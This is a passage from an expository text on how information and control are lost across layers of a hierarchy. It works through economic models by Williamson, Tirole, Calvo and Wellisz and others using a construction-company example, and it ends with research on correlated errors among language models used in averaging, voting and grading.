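Nobody can gain by departing from this arrangement. An engineer whose repair costs exactly 10 wants 40, which is halfway between the two payments, so either word suits the engineer. A site manager who hears "large" expects a cost of 55 and also wants to spend 40, so either word suits him too. The chief executive knows that some of the "small" repairs are really large, and pays the average cost of the repairs reported under each word. Occasionally softening "large" to "small" works because it raises the payment for "small" from 5 to 25, so an engineer with a minor repair no longer has to exaggerate to get a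 tolerable sum.

The chief executive's typical error falls only slightly, from 28.9 to 26.6, and the pattern depends on the site manager softening messages at exactly the right rate, which he has no reason to prefer to any other. This shows that adding a biased person to a chain is not always harmful, though a company seems unlikely to set up such an arrangement on purpose.

Liang mainly studies the alternative of delegating the decision. If the engineer who wants 10 more than needed may spend up to 90 without asking, the chief executive's typical error is 9.3, compared with 17.6 when he relies on reports of "small" or "large". But in Liang's hierarchy the top cannot deal directly with the bottom, and a senior official decides how much discretion to pass on. The best arrangement is possible only if the senior's bias lies between those of the top and the junior. A senior who wants 5 less than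 needed will cap the engineer at 80. One who wants 20 more will set a floor of 30, so a repair that needs 5 thousand will use 30 thousand. The direction of this authority leakage is predictable because each senior trims the range at the end he dislikes. With some combinations of bias, the loss is so large that the top does better to keep the decision and rely on vague messages.

### Agreement with the boss, loyalty to the staff

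Canice Prendergast's "A Theory of Yes Men" (1993) assumes only that the reporter cares about pay, whereas in cheap-talk models the reporter cares about the decision. A firm wants subordinates to put effort into gathering information, but it often has only the manager's own impression to judge their accuracy by. Rewarding reports that come close to that impression encourages effort, but it also encourages subordinates to guess what the manager thinks. If an engineer's measurements point to a cost of 60 and the engineer knows the manager expects 40, a report of 50 is the safer choice. The manager takes it as partial independent confirmation, although the manager's own opinion partly shaped the report. Prendergast's explanation fits Downs's claim about preconceptions better than his claim about optimism, because a pessimistic manager would receive pessimistic reports.

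*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) reverses the direction of loyalty. In its model, an owner employs a supervisor to watch a worker who makes parts, some of them faulty. The owner can see only that the parts arrive, while the supervisor tests a sample and reports how many failed. If the supervisor earns a fixed salary and has no side dealings with the worker, the supervisor gains nothing by lying. The owner then learns everything the supervisor knows for the price of that salary, and the extra layer loses no information.

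Side deals between the worker and the supervisor can keep the owner from learning about faults. Suppose the worker loses 5 dollars for each reported fault and the supervisor finds four. Reporting none saves the worker 20 dollars, which the two can share. In Tirole's example, an owner who could otherwise learn everything cheaply learns nothing at any price, and would do better not to hire a supervisor. Tirole presents this as an extreme case. If the owner can observe something related to quality, such as how many parts customers return, the supervisor's pay can depend on it, and hiring a supervisor is worthwhile again.

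The rewards are rarely money, which an owner could trace. Workers can avoid strikes and complaints, a defense contractor can later hire the civil servant who oversaw it, and a doctoral student can do research for an adviser who writes a warm reference. Tirole relies on what he calls casual evidence and on the sociologist Michel Crozier, who studied a Paris accounting agency and the French tobacco monopoly. Crozier found that foremen usually sided with their workers when their superiors wanted information about the shops, and that defending the workers made a foreman's shop calmer.

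Such bargains form more easily between a supervisor and his workers than between a supervisor and the top. The workers know what the supervisor saw and can tell whether he kept his side of the bargain, while the owner would need years of results to judge the supervisor's loyalty. Upper managers also change jobs more often, so the supervisor will deal with the same workers for longer than with the same boss. Downs's official softens bad news to please his superior and Tirole's does so to please his subordinates, but the top receives the same favorable report. A company that replaced its ambitious managers with loyal, unambitious ones might reduce the distortion Downs describes but worsen the one Tirole describes.

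Superiors who expect subordinates to filter information stop asking for it. Tirole observes that companies seldom ask foremen to estimate their workers' effort, and he argues that information from a biased source will tend to be limited as well as biased. Longer reports would not recover information that superiors have stopped requesting. A researcher who counts cases of collusion will also underestimate its effects, because organizations have already arranged their questions and rewards to avoid it.

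Tirole was cautious about extending the argument to whole chains of command. He compared a private firm, supervised by its shareholders, with a public firm, supervised by a government agency on its customers' behalf. The agency adds a layer in which information can be lost. He expected the loss to be larger the less the agency's staff gained from good results, but the evidence he knew, mostly French, made him doubt that they worked less hard or knew less than shareholders. He also noted that earlier theorists of firm size, including Williamson, assumed that middle managers chose how closely to supervise but reported their findings honestly.

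## Williamson: control loss as a limit on firm size

Tullock's dictator gained from every layer he added, but he paid no wages. A firm has to pay for all the hours its staff work, including hours that don't serve its purposes. Williamson included these wages in a model of a firm with many layers and found that profit rises with the number of layers up to a point and then falls.

### Output, wages and profit

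In Williamson's firm each manager has s subordinates, and only the people in the bottom layer make anything. A firm with n layers has n − 1 links and s^(n−1) production workers. If everything they did served the aims of the top, each would make one unit of output. But only a fraction a of a superior's intentions survives each link, and the losses multiply, so output is

Q = a^(n−1) × s^(n−1) = (as)^(n−1).

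Each unit sells at a price P and uses materials and other non-wage inputs that cost r. Production workers earn w₀. Wages rise by a factor β with each layer, so their managers earn βw₀, the managers above them β²w₀, and so on. The wages of all the layers add up to w₀(s^n − β^n)/(s − β). Williamson drops β^n, which is tiny next to s^n, and gets

net revenue = P(as)^(n−1) − w₀s^n/(s − β) − r(as)^(n−1).

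Suppose that a worker in the construction company would bring in $100,000 a year after materials if every hour followed the plan (this is P − r), and that workers earn $50,000. Each manager has ten subordinates and earns 1.6 times as much as each of them, and each link loses a tenth of the work. In the model's notation, s = 10, β = 1.6, a = 0.9 and w₀/(P − r) = 0.5.

| Layers | Production workers | Cumulative control | Sales less materials | Wages | Profit | Profit per worker |
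|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 90% | $0.90m | $0.58m | $0.32m | $32,000 |
| 3 | 100 | 81% | $8.1m | $5.9m | $2.2m | $21,700 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 73% | $72.9m | $59.5m | $13.4m | $13,400 |
| 5 | 10,000 | 66% | $656m | $595m | $61m | $6,100 |
| 6 | 100,000 | 59% | $5,905m | $5,952m | −$47m | −$500 |

Each new layer multiplies the number of workers by ten but output by only nine, while total wages grow about tenfold. Profit per worker therefore falls from the start. Total profit keeps rising for a while because there are so many more workers, until adding a sixth layer turns a $61 million profit into a loss.

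### The most profitable depth

To find the best depth, Williamson treats n as a number that can take any value, including fractions, and looks for the point where net revenue stops rising. There, the sales that a little more depth would add just equal the wages it would add:

(P − r)(as)^(n−1) ln(as) = w₀s^n ln s / (s − β),

where ln is the natural logarithm. Dividing both sides by (P − r)s^(n−1) ln(as) leaves cumulative control alone on the left:

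a^(n−1) = [w₀/(P − r)] × [s/(s − β)] × [ln s / ln(as)].

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln a gives the best number of layers:

n* = 1 + [ln(w₀/(P − r)) + ln(s/(s − β)) + ln(ln s / ln(as))] / ln a.

In the construction company the three factors are 0.5, 1.19 and 1.048, and their product is 0.624. Dividing the logarithm of that product, −0.472, by ln 0.9, which is −0.105, gives 4.48 links, so n* is about 5.5 layers. At that depth cumulative control is 62 percent, the workforce is about 30,000 and the profit is about $86 million. A pyramid with the same span everywhere must have a whole number of layers, and the best whole number is five.

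The factor of 0.5 is the worker's wage as a share of what a fully controlled worker would bring in. The factor of 1.19 adds the cost of management, since every $100 of production wages requires another $19 for managers. Their product, 0.595, is the share of work that must follow the plan for the company to break even. With the remaining factor, 1.048, the company stops growing a little before that point, because a larger workforce needs a longer chain of command, which lowers control over existing workers as well as new ones.

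The result takes a more familiar form when output is written as a function of the number of workers N instead of the number of layers. In the example, output is N^0.954, because ln 9 / ln 10 = 0.954, so doubling the workforce raises output by 94 percent. These are the diminishing returns to management that economists had been looking for since Coase, and they are mild. They limit the firm because everything else in the model grows in proportion to size, so even a small disadvantage eventually uses up the margin. With an exponent so close to 1, a small change in the margin makes a large change in the best size.

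Managers' wages alone would not limit the size of a firm. Goubko and Mishin, in *Optimal Hierarchies in Firms*, trace this point to Martin Beckmann's 1960 model, which counts only managers' pay as an administrative cost. Beckmann showed that administrative costs rise roughly in proportion to firm size and concluded that they cannot set a maximum. In the construction company, these costs add about 19 percent to production wages whether it employs a thousand workers or a million. Canbäck (1997), in *Limits of Firm Size*, notes that Williamson's argument also does not rely on rising prices for labor or materials, or on uncertainty about the future.

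Fidelity affects the depth of the most profitable firm much more than how much control the firm retains. The right-hand side of the equation for a^(n−1) contains a only in the last factor, which stays close to 1 when fidelity is high. A firm with better links would therefore add layers until cumulative control had fallen almost as far as before. As a approaches 1, the most profitable size grows without limit.

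### Depth for breadth

Williamson's explanation of why fidelity is below 1 starts with a busy chief executive, who can learn about new divisions only by learning less about the old ones. Deputies don't remove the problem. If the construction company grows from four divisions to eight and two deputies take four each, the chief executive has time for both deputies but now hears about every site through one more retelling. Williamson adds that superiors are normally more competent than their subordinates, so the expansion also moves decisions to less capable people.

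Control can be lost even when nobody wants the wrong thing, so the 62 percent in the example could arise in a company full of Downs's statesmen. Suppose the chief executive forbids columns on foundations poured in frost but has no time to say whether the ban covers foundations where the crew used heated blankets. A regional manager who wants exactly what the chief executive wants still has to guess, and a wrong guess stops good work or allows bad work. The mistake may also go unnoticed. People in Bartlett's experiments could change a story drastically and still believe that they had passed on everything important.

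Still, this is a reason to include a in the model, not a derivation of it. Mookherjee (2009) points out in *Incentives in Hierarchies* that the formal model takes both a and β as given without explaining their sources. The same value of a could describe a firm where honest people mishear or one where careful people cheat. Economists who later tried to explain a had to choose between these causes, and they mostly chose cheating.

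### When a wider span lowers fidelity

In the basic model a manager controls fifty subordinates as well as five. Widening the span then always pays, because it saves both managers and links. Williamson therefore worked out a second version in which fidelity falls as the span rises:

a = exp(−ks²),

where the constant k measures how quickly a manager's attention thins out. If fidelity is 90 percent at a span of ten, then at a span of twenty it is 0.9⁴, or 66 percent, and at a span of five it is 97 percent. The table gives the most profitable balance between close attention and a short chain for a workforce of a given size, with the wages and prices of the construction company.

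| Production workers | Best span | Links | Cumulative control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.6 | 3.7 | 85% |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 5.1 | 82% |
| 100,000 | 5.8 | 6.5 | 79% |
| 1,000,000 | 5.5 | 8.1 | 77% |

Williamson found that larger firms have more layers and narrower spans. Information passes through more people in a large firm, so it is worth paying for more managers to reduce the loss at each transfer. Mookherjee warns that this pattern seems to depend on the formula for a, and Williamson gives no measurements to support choosing that formula over another.

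With 10,000 workers, the construction company would make about $141 million at a span of six, compared with $61 million at a span of ten. Choosing the span changes the company's most profitable size far more than its profit. If it can choose both its span and its size, the best firm has about 55 million workers, with a span of five and eleven links. That is more than fifty times the size of the largest American business Canbäck found. Both versions of the model give the same fidelity for a manager with ten subordinates, but their best firm sizes differ by a factor of nearly two thousand. This makes it hard to use the model to predict how large a particular company should be, although it can still show that a best size exists.

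### What the limit depends on

Besides fixing the span, Williamson assumes the same loss at every link, whether it joins a foreman to a crew or a division head to the chief executive. This keeps the formula short, but without it there may be no limit on firm size. If the loss shrank quickly enough toward the top, the product of the fidelities would level off above zero, and a firm that was profitable at that level could grow indefinitely.

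Williamson's model also assumes that no layer recovers what another has lost. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn defend this assumption by arguing that it would be odd if an instruction garbled by the first manager reached the worker in its original form. That is reasonable for a figure, such as the strength of a concrete core, but less so for an order whose purpose is clear to the person receiving it. A site manager who receives a muddled instruction about winter foundations may know enough about concrete to do what the chief executive meant. Robin Marris and Dennis Mueller rejected the assumption on other grounds in 1980.

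Williamson's model also makes the strong assumption that the firm can sell any amount at the same price. A boss with ten workers produces nine units for $580,000 in wages, or about $64,000 a unit, while the five-layer company spends about $91,000 a unit. If small firms could enter the trade freely, they would undersell the large company until the price no longer covered its wages. Williamson avoids this by supposing that expansion has already used up the economies of specialization, so the larger firm must have had some earlier advantage that the equations leave out. His formula therefore gives the size at which a firm facing a certain price should stop growing, but doesn't explain why the price is high enough for such a firm to exist.

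Other economists have built models in which prices adjust. In Chen's (2013) model, competing firms choose how many layers to have, how many people each manager supervises and how much effort to require of their staff. When the technology for monitoring and motivating workers improves for every firm, competition becomes fiercer, the smallest firms close and the average firm grows. Better control also makes firms larger in Williamson's model, but there each firm grows without affecting its rivals.

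In Williamson's model, work that departs from the plan produces nothing and does no harm, so the company with five layers pays 10,000 people and gets the output of 6,561. The best firm would be smaller if some of the lost work did damage, and larger if some of it were useful.

Finally, Williamson assumes that a stays the same over time. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn dropped this assumption in a computer simulation of one superior and one subordinate, both perfectly honest. The superior's orders and questions are only as good as her current picture of the work. A poor question brings a poor answer, which makes her next order and question worse, although the subordinate also volunteers some information that helps to correct her picture. In eight of ten runs of 100 decision periods, control collapsed suddenly at an unpredictable moment and never recovered. The same happened in the other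 two when they were run for longer.

They infer that every organization eventually becomes uncontrollable. But in an earlier version of the simulation, the quality of the answers was proportional to the quality of the questions, and control rose and fell without collapsing. They considered this unrealistic and raised the quality of the questions to the power of 1.2, so that a bad question does disproportionate harm. The collapses appeared only after this change. They cite experiments in which people distorted a message more when it made less sense to them, which supports using a curve but doesn't establish how steep it should be. The simulation therefore gives stronger evidence that a superior's ignorance can lead to more ignorance than that it always will.

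### Workers who cannot tell when someone is watching

The most serious objection to Williamson's limit came eleven years after his article, in Calvo and Wellisz's *Supervision, Loss of Control, and the Optimum Size of the Firm* (1978). Williamson had left the fraction a unexplained. Calvo and Wellisz explained it by assuming that employees, including supervisors, dislike work and will do less of it if they can get away with it.

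In the version Mookherjee sets out, everyone is equally able and chooses what share of the week to work. Supervisors divide their time equally among their subordinates. The more time a supervisor has for each subordinate, the more likely the owner is to learn how much that person worked. If the owner learns someone's hours, the owner pays only for those hours. Otherwise the owner assumes a full week and pays a full wage. People therefore work harder when they are supervised more closely.

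An owner who supervises everyone alone soon reaches a limit. Her hours are fixed, so each worker she adds lowers her chance of catching the others slacking, and eventually they do almost nothing for their pay. She can hire supervisors, but they will idle too unless she supervises them. One might expect each layer to slack a little because the layer above does, and the slack to accumulate just as Williamson said.

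Control loss need not limit a firm's size. Suppose the owner can supervise ten workers closely enough that each works 80 percent of the week, producing $80,000 and costing $50,000 on average. She makes $300,000. Now she turns the ten into supervisors and watches them as closely as before, so they still work 80 percent of the week. Each has only four-fifths of her supervising time, so each can watch eight workers as closely as she watched ten. The 80 new workers face the same chance of being caught idle as the original ten did, so they also work 80 percent of the week. The owner can add layers this way as often as she likes.

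| Links | Production workers | Supervisors | Profit | Profit per production worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | $0.3m | $30,000 |
| 2 | 80 | 10 | $1.9m | $23,750 |
| 3 | 640 | 90 | $14.7m | $22,970 |
| 4 | 5,120 | 730 | $117.1m | $22,870 |

Profit per worker falls at first because the owner has to pay supervisors, but it settles near $22,860, and total profit grows without limit as the firm adds layers. Calvo and Wellisz's condition for this is that the owner earns more by supervising a small workforce ($300,000 here) than by doing a production job full time ($100,000). Each added layer increases her profit by the difference between these two sums times a tenth of the number of new workers.

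In Calvo and Wellisz's model, every link in this firm has a loss of 20 percent, but the losses don't multiply, so the workers at the bottom still work 80 percent of the week. In Williamson's model, four links with a fidelity of 0.8 would leave only 41 percent control. The models differ in how a lazy supervisor affects the firm. In Williamson's model, the supervisor's shortfall spoils part of the work of everyone below, whereas in Calvo and Wellisz's, a supervisor who is idle for a fifth of the week has a smaller crew that works as hard as any other.

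Calvo and Wellisz found that loss of control may limit the firm's size after all if employees know when they are being monitored, because they would then work only while a supervisor was present. If a supervisor can watch one person at a time, an owner with a forty-hour week gets at most forty hours of work a week from her staff, however many she employs. Adding a layer of supervisors does not help, because her forty hours produce forty hours of supervision, which produce forty hours of work, and she has to pay the supervisors as well. If her visits are unannounced, the same forty hours can influence many more people, because each of them works in case she comes.

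Calvo and Wellisz also explain why wages rise toward the top, which Williamson had assumed. Employees in their model are essentially identical, so the differences in pay do not reflect talent. An idle hour near the top leaves more people unwatched than an idle hour near the bottom, so the owner has a reason to pay higher wages near the top to prevent it.

### Replies and further models

Camacho and White (1981) replied to Calvo and Wellisz in the *Journal of Political Economy* with *A Note on Loss of Control and the Optimum Size*. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn consider that the note refuted Calvo and Wellisz mathematically, and that only "brave additional assumptions" could rescue the claim that firms have no size limit. This verdict is too strong for Mookherjee's version of the argument, in which the arithmetic holds at every step, as the table shows. Whether real supervision resembles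 the supervision in the model is still open to dispute.

Mookherjee reports two attempts to make the model more realistic, and the result held in both under what he considers reasonable conditions. In Datta's 1996 paper, the owner cannot observe supervisors' effort and judges them by their workers' output. In Tsumagari's 1999 paper, supervisors' areas overlap and the owner checks their reports against each other. Tsumagari's firm can grow by adding neighboring supervisors who check each other, so losses don't accumulate through layers.

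Dishonest reports matter more. Calvo and Wellisz assume that supervisors report truthfully to the owner, but supervisors in Tirole's model have an incentive to collude with the workers. Mookherjee describes an example, also from Datta, in which collusion does limit the firm's size. The owner deters it by checking audits of successive layers for inconsistencies, which become less likely to appear as the firm grows. In Tsumagari's model, the firm grows horizontally and collusion does not limit its size. Mookherjee concludes that economists still lack a workable model in which collusion determines the size of a firm.

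Qian (1994), in *Incentives and Loss of Control in an Optimal Hierarchy*, put Williamson's multiplication back into a model with incentives. Managers in Qian's firm affect output directly. If workers put in 90 percent of full effort and each of two managers above them does the same, output is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 73 percent of its maximum. The owner fires no one but pays nothing to anyone caught working less than the agreed amount. A subordinate who shares a manager with nine others has a one-in-ten chance of being caught, so the wage has to be ten times the amount that would compensate the subordinate for the effort. With twenty subordinates per manager, it would have to be twenty times that amount. Wider spans in this model require fewer managers but raise everyone's wages.

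If people can only work fully or not at all, the owner makes everyone work fully, nothing is lost, and the firm can grow indefinitely. Researchers disagree about the case where people can work any share of the week and nobody can be made to work all of it. Mookherjee argues that effort then stays some distance below the maximum in every layer, so the losses accumulate and limit the firm's size. Goubko and Mishin instead report that profit in Qian's model always increases with size.

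The arithmetic supports Goubko and Mishin unless the pay needed for extra effort rises extremely fast. Higher layers contain fewer people, so the owner can afford to pay them more for coming closer to full effort. Suppose the lowest managers fall 10 percent short, the layer above 5 percent, the next 2.5 percent, and so on. However many layers there are, the managers' combined effort stays above 81 percent. If halving the shortfall requires doubling the pay, with a span of ten each layer of managers costs a fifth as much as the one below it, and all the layers together cost only a quarter more than the lowest. This fits Qian's own summary that, as the hierarchy expands, the top managers work harder and earn more, while workers do less and earn less.

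In Goubko and Mishin's own model, too, whether firm size has a limit depends on whether losses shrink toward the top. Managers choose how much attention to give each subordinate, and perfect control is infinitely expensive. A manager's pay rises as a power of the number of people below. If that power is greater than 1, managers of large units exert less control than managers of small ones, losses grow toward the top, and the firm has a best size. If it is less than 1, managers of large units exert more control and there may be no limit. In the pay research they cite, the power is between 0.2 and 0.4. At 0.3, a manager with ten times as many people below earns about twice as much. The construction company's wages rise by a factor of 1.6 for every tenfold increase in the number of people below, which corresponds to a power of 0.2.

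By this test, control loss should not limit the size of real firms. But the test assumes that pay measures how hard a unit is to control and that managers pass on what they learn without distortion. Pay may also reflect bargaining power or custom, and Tullock's argument about promotion suggests that control loss may limit firm size after all. If schemers collect in the upper ranks, control loss is greater at the links there than at the links below, however much the firm pays managers to work hard.

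Private information can also make losses multiply. McAfee and McMillan (1990), in *Organizational diseconomies of scale*, found that a firm's inefficiency varies with the length of its hierarchy and that the costs of running the hierarchy limit the firm's size. In a simplified example, a repair is worth $100,000 to the construction company, and its cost, which only the crew knows, is equally likely to be any amount from nothing to $100,000. A chief executive dealing directly with the crew does best by offering $50,000, which the crew accepts half the time. If a manager sits between them and keeps whatever is left of the budget, the chief executive does best by offering the manager $50,000, the manager offers the crew $25,000, and only a quarter of the repairs get done. With a second manager, only an eighth get done.

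Each link halves the number of repairs, which is Williamson's formula with a = 0.5, although nobody misheard or forgot anything. The managers cause no loss if they can buy the job in advance, because a manager who pays the chief executive a fixed fee and then receives the full $100,000 for each repair will offer the crew $50,000, just as the chief executive would. Mookherjee describes the same solution to collusion in Tirole's model, where an owner can in effect sell the firm to a supervisor who does not mind risk. Few middle managers could afford to buy their part of a company, and fewer would want to bear the risk.

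### Lost effort and lost information

Calvo and Wellisz showed that an owner can keep a large workforce busy, which removes one of Williamson's reasons for expecting a limit on firm size. If a stands for effort, the losses need not multiply from layer to layer, and in most of the later models the firm can grow as long as supervisors check on people without warning. But Calvo and Wellisz left out the loss that Williamson described at greatest length. Their owner already knows what the workers should do and needs to learn only how long they did it. She receives a truthful report on every worker, 5,850 people in the firm with four links, and reading the reports takes none of her time.

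The head of a construction company needs a different kind of report, with details such as weak concrete under the east wall and the fact that nobody has sampled the north wall. If those details are lost, a crew can work a full week on the wrong foundation. Surprise visits can't correct an order that was wrong because the chief executive misunderstood the site. So if a stands for the fraction of a message that survives retelling, Calvo and Wellisz's argument does not apply. Williamson's conclusion then follows from his assumptions. If every link loses at least some fixed fraction, nothing restores the loss, and the firm pays for work that doesn't serve its goals, there is a size beyond which growth costs more than it brings in. The algebra does not determine how large that size is or whether retelling really loses a fixed fraction at every link.

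Williamson later relied on other explanations as well. Canbäck lists four from *Markets and Hierarchies* (1975): communication between layers is distorted, senior managers become less answerable to staff and shareholders, employees care less about work whose purpose they cannot see, and large firms tend to pay for tenure and position instead of results. In 1984 Williamson asked why a large firm cannot do everything that a collection of small firms can do, and more. If a company bought ten small builders and left them alone except where it could improve on their decisions, it seems that it could never do worse than they did separately. Under the 1967 formula it could do worse, because adding a layer loses a tenth of the work even if the new head gives no orders. Williamson answered that the owners of the small builders had worked for their own profit, and that a large firm trying to reproduce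 this incentive among its employees would face costs and side effects that the separate builders had not.

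## Random error, shared bias and correction along the chain

Whether losses build up from link to link, as Williamson assumed, depends on the kind of error people make and where each manager gets information.

### What a summary cannot add

The site manager in the construction company reads the engineer's laboratory sheets and writes a report, and the regional manager sees only the report. Call the true condition of the foundation Y, the sheets C and the report M. The foundation can influence the report only through the sheets, so the three form a chain, Y – C – M. By a theorem of information theory called the data processing inequality,

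I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M).

Here I(Y; C) is the mutual information between the foundation and the sheets, the average amount by which reading the sheets reduces uncertainty about the foundation. It is measured in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. In words, a report can't contain more information about the foundation than the papers its author worked from.

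Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, apply the inequality to language-model agents and prove that the best decision based on the original information is at least as good as the best decision based on a message derived from it. This holds because someone who has the sheets could write the same report from them and then decide exactly as its reader would.

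This inequality is weaker than Williamson's assumption of the same loss at every link. It rules out a gain in information but allows the two sides to be equal, as they are when a site manager forwards the sheets unchanged. Ten managers in a row could do the same and lose nothing.

The inequality also applies only when a layer has no source but the layer below. If the regional manager looks up the temperature on the night of the pour, their report can contain more about the foundation than the one they received. The inequality compares the best possible use of the sheets with the best possible use of the report. Tran and Kiela point out that a language model may use a long or noisy text badly, and the inequality does not establish whether a half-understood text is more useful than a good summary of it. People can use long texts badly too, and a chief executive with one free afternoon would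 probably learn more from a ten-page summary than from 10,000 pages of records.

### A yes or no across six links

Suppose the message is only whether the foundation is safe, and each of six links reverses the answer 5 percent of the time. The answer arrives wrong when an odd number of links reverse it, which has a probability of

(1 − 0.9⁶) / 2 = 23%,

where 0.9 is 1 − 2 × 0.05. The term 0.9⁶ has the form of Williamson's formula with a fidelity of 0.9, applied to the message's advantage over a coin toss. If "safe" and "unsafe" are equally likely at the start, the message carries one bit when it leaves the engineer, 0.71 bits after one link, 0.34 after four and 0.21 after six.

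Repetition can slow this down. Suppose everyone writes the answer three times, with independent slips. If each person copies the three answers one by one and only the chief executive takes the majority, the result is wrong 14 percent of the time. If each person instead takes the majority and writes that three times, the result is wrong only 4 percent of the time, with the same amount of writing. Comparing the answers at every link adds no information about the foundation, so the inequality still holds, but it removes most slips before a second one can make the majority wrong.

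A manager who is short of space will cut repetition first, which makes random errors harder to correct. Repetition doesn't correct a misunderstanding, though, because a site manager who misreads the laboratory sheet will repeat the same wrong answer.

### What averaging removes

Many figures reach the top as averages. Suppose the chief executive wants to know how far along the company's building projects are on average, as a percentage. Everyone at the bottom misjudges one project by a random error whose spread (standard deviation) is σ. Each manager averages s reports and then adds an error of her own with the same spread, perhaps by misreading a line or rounding. If the errors in the reports she receives have variance v (the square of the spread), the variance of her own report is

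v/s + σ².

As this step repeats from layer to layer, the variance approaches σ² × s/(s − 1). With ten reports per manager, this limit is 1.11σ², however long the chain is. Each manager removes nine-tenths of the variance she inherits, so most of what remains comes from her own error.

Now suppose everyone also rounds progress up by b points. If b is 2, the average of ten figures that are each 2 points too high is also 2 points too high, and the manager adds another 2. After m links the bias is mb. The table uses a spread of 5 points and a bias of 2 points per link.

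| Links | Spread if each manager gets one report | Spread if each manager averages ten | Bias in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 2 |
| 2 | 7.1 | 5.2 | 4 |
| 4 | 10.0 | 5.3 | 8 |
| 6 | 12.2 | 5.3 | 12 |
| 9 | 15.0 | 5.3 | 18 |

After six links, enough for a million workers at a span of ten, each of the ten figures that reach the chief executive has a spread of 5.3 points and a bias of 12. Averaging those ten as well reduces the spread to 1.7 but leaves the bias at 12, so the estimate looks precise but is seven spreads away from the truth. Even a small bias per link eventually causes more error than the noise. At 2 points per link, the bias exceeds the spread from the third link on, and at half a point it would do so from the eleventh.

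Majority votes have a similar effect on yes-or-no answers. If each person takes the majority answer of three subordinates, who rely on separate observers, and reverses it 5 percent of the time when passing it on, a message is wrong 6 percent of the time after six links. Without the votes, it would be wrong 23 percent of the time. Adding more links hardly raises the error rate with voting, but a single six-link message requires 243 people to look at the same foundation. If each link reverses more than one answer in six, the message still gets closer to a coin toss with each added link, even with voting.

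Averaging also hides rare, serious problems. One dangerous foundation among a hundred thousand projects has almost no effect on the company's average, so a chief executive who receives only averages will never hear of it.

### When reporters make the same mistakes

Real errors usually fall between independent slips and a slant that everyone shares. Statisticians describe the overlap with a correlation ρ, which is 0 when errors are unrelated and 1 when they are identical. Averaging N reports with correlation ρ reduces the variance only as much as averaging

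N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent reports would. As N grows, this number approaches 1/ρ. With a correlation of 0.2, even ten thousand reports are worth no more than five independent ones.

Copies of one language model have errors that overlap far more than that, at least when they estimate quantities. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.5 million answers from 15 models to 529 questions that can only be answered by estimating. They measured errors in powers of ten and averaged the answers within teams of copies of one model. The median correlation between two copies' errors was 0.906, which makes thirty copies equivalent to about 1.1 independent answers. Averaging thirty copies reduced error by a median of 1.7 percent compared with a single copy. The reduction would have been 74 to 79 percent if the errors had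 been independent and had no common direction on each question.

The copies answered before any communication, so they were not influencing one another, and each copy's deviation from the model's average answer to a question was unrelated to the other copies' deviations. But that average was far from the truth, and every copy shared its error. The shared error acts like a bias whose size and direction change from question to question, which makes it harder to remove than a constant bias. When Fortuna and Bertalanič recalibrated the answers using questions with known answers, they removed the models' overall tendency to guess too high but not the errors on particular questions. Three rounds of debate shrank the differences within teams by 93 percent but left the shared error unchanged.

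Using different models helps only modestly. In the same experiment, the errors of different models had a correlation of 0.59. Mixing five models of similar accuracy lowered the error by 6.6 percent compared with teams of copies, but no mixture beat the most accurate model. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, compared with the one third expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Better models should therefore make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may be harder for another model to catch.

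Shared errors matter whenever one model checks another's report. Kim and colleagues had strong models grade weaker ones and found that the graders gave them too much credit, because a grader that makes the same mistake marks it as correct. Majority voting has the same weakness. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4 percent of the questions, but the majority vote was right on only 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent. The models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time.

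Some of the overlap in errors comes from the evidence rather than the models. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) covers three models from different developers that judged the outcomes of real events so that bets on them could be settled. When the DeepSeek model was wrong, the Llama model was also wrong 77 percent of the time, typically because the documents they retrieved were ambiguous, incomplete or misleading. If three agents read the same misleading log, replacing one with a different model won't help much.

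Averaging does not reduce the shared part of the error. If each layer makes a new shared mistake, unrelated to the one before, the mistakes partly offset each other. If every layer repeats the same mistake, as when copies of one model all round progress up when a log is unclear, the mistakes add up in full, as a slant does. The table gives the spread of a figure after six links, with ten reports per manager and a spread of 5 points per link.

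| Correlation within a layer | New shared mistake at each layer | Same shared mistake at every layer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| 0.2 | 7.2 | 14.2 |
| 0.6 | 10.1 | 23.5 |
| 0.9 | 11.7 | 28.5 |

A single chain of people with unrelated errors and no averaging has a spread of 12.2. At a correlation of 0.9, averaging ten reports at every step is barely better, and it is much worse if the layers repeat the same mistake. The last column is an upper limit because some mistakes can't happen twice. For example, a layer can't drop the word "frost" if an earlier layer already has. The correlations come from estimation questions that models answered from memory, so agents summarizing a detailed log might share fewer errors.

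### Correcting mistakes on the way

Under some conditions, extra layers reduce the work lost to each error. Sobel (1992), in *How to Count to One Thousand*, considers someone counting a thousand one-dollar bills who sometimes loses count and has to start again. If that happens once in 300 bills, counting straight through takes about 8,200 steps on average, because most attempts fail before the end. Counting piles of 25 and then counting the 40 piles takes about 1,090, because a lapse while counting bills means recounting only the current pile. For a larger sum, the counter would group the piles into bigger piles. The number of levels would grow with the logarithm of the sum, as the number of links in a company grows with the logarithm of its size, but the work per bill would stay about the same.

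Sobel assumes that people know when they have made a mistake. If they don't, he writes, dividing the task need not help. He gives one case in which it still does, borrowed from the economist Ariel Rubinstein. Two prisoners who can't communicate have agreed to escape on a certain day months ahead, and each must count the days alone. They are much more likely to choose the same day if they can see the moon, because three full moons and five days are easier to count reliably than eighty-nine days. Since the moon's phases are independent of their counts, each prisoner can use them to correct earlier errors.

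Marris and Mueller made a related claim about companies in 1980, which van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn report and reject. In their equation, X at level L is the message that arrives there, purporting to come from level L + 1 above it:

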